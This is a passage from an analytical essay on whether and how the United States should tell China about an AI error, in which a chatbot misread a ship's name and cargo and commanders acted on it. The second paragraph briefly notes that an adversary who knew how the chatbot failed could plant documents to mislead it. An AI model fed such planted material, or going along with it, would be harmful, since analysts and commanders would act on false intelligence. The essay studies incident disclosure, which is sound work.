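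The closest equivalents to a malicious file or server address in this case were the ship's name and the cargo details that the chatbot had misread. If given these details, Beijing could have checked them against its own records and corrected any error, but it would also have learned which documents the Americans had collected.

The weakness was in how the military checked its intelligence. A chatbot's guess had passed through the system as an ordinary report, and Schuler writes that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about an American ship, so Washington has an interest in their learning from this one. But it also has a reason to be vague, because if Beijing knew exactly how the chatbot had gone wrong, it could plant documents to mislead the next analyst. A general warning to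 have people check AI reports against the original evidence would bring much of the benefit with little of that risk.

The United States could hardly send the full forensic record, because the chatbot had used classified signals intelligence. Even a description of the error might show China which communications the United States could intercept. The disclosure dilemma is as strong here as in any spying case, although nobody in China had done anything wrong.

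The two governments would have had little disagreement about who did it. An American analyst had used the chatbot and American commanders had acted on the result, so Beijing would have held the US government responsible. The governments might have found it harder to agree on an apology. In 1993 Washington accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the United States refused to apologise. That case also shows that intelligence agencies could make such a mistake long before they had chatbots.

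It is unclear whether the case would count as an AI incident under the 2026 agreement. Bessent spoke of runaway agents and non-state actors, whereas this chatbot gave a wrong answer to an official who believed it. Beijing could reasonably argue that the case should count because few AI errors have come closer to causing a clash between the two armed forces. The public AI Incident Database includes the case but dates it to 18 September, the day of CNN's story, rather than to the spring. Bucknall and colleagues note that such databases rely on news articles, so they can record a secret near miss only after someone talks to a reporter.

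A message would have been most useful before the aircraft took off. Washington could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, and the ship's owner might have produced the cargo papers within hours. But if the accusation had been true, the question would have given China a chance to move or hide the cargo. The false report made the accusation look almost certain, so *p* seemed close to 1 and asking seemed foolish. If officials had treated the chatbot's answer as an unchecked guess and put *p* at 50%, the question would have been worth asking, because in the earlier illustration a bare notice was worth sending for any *p* below 75%.
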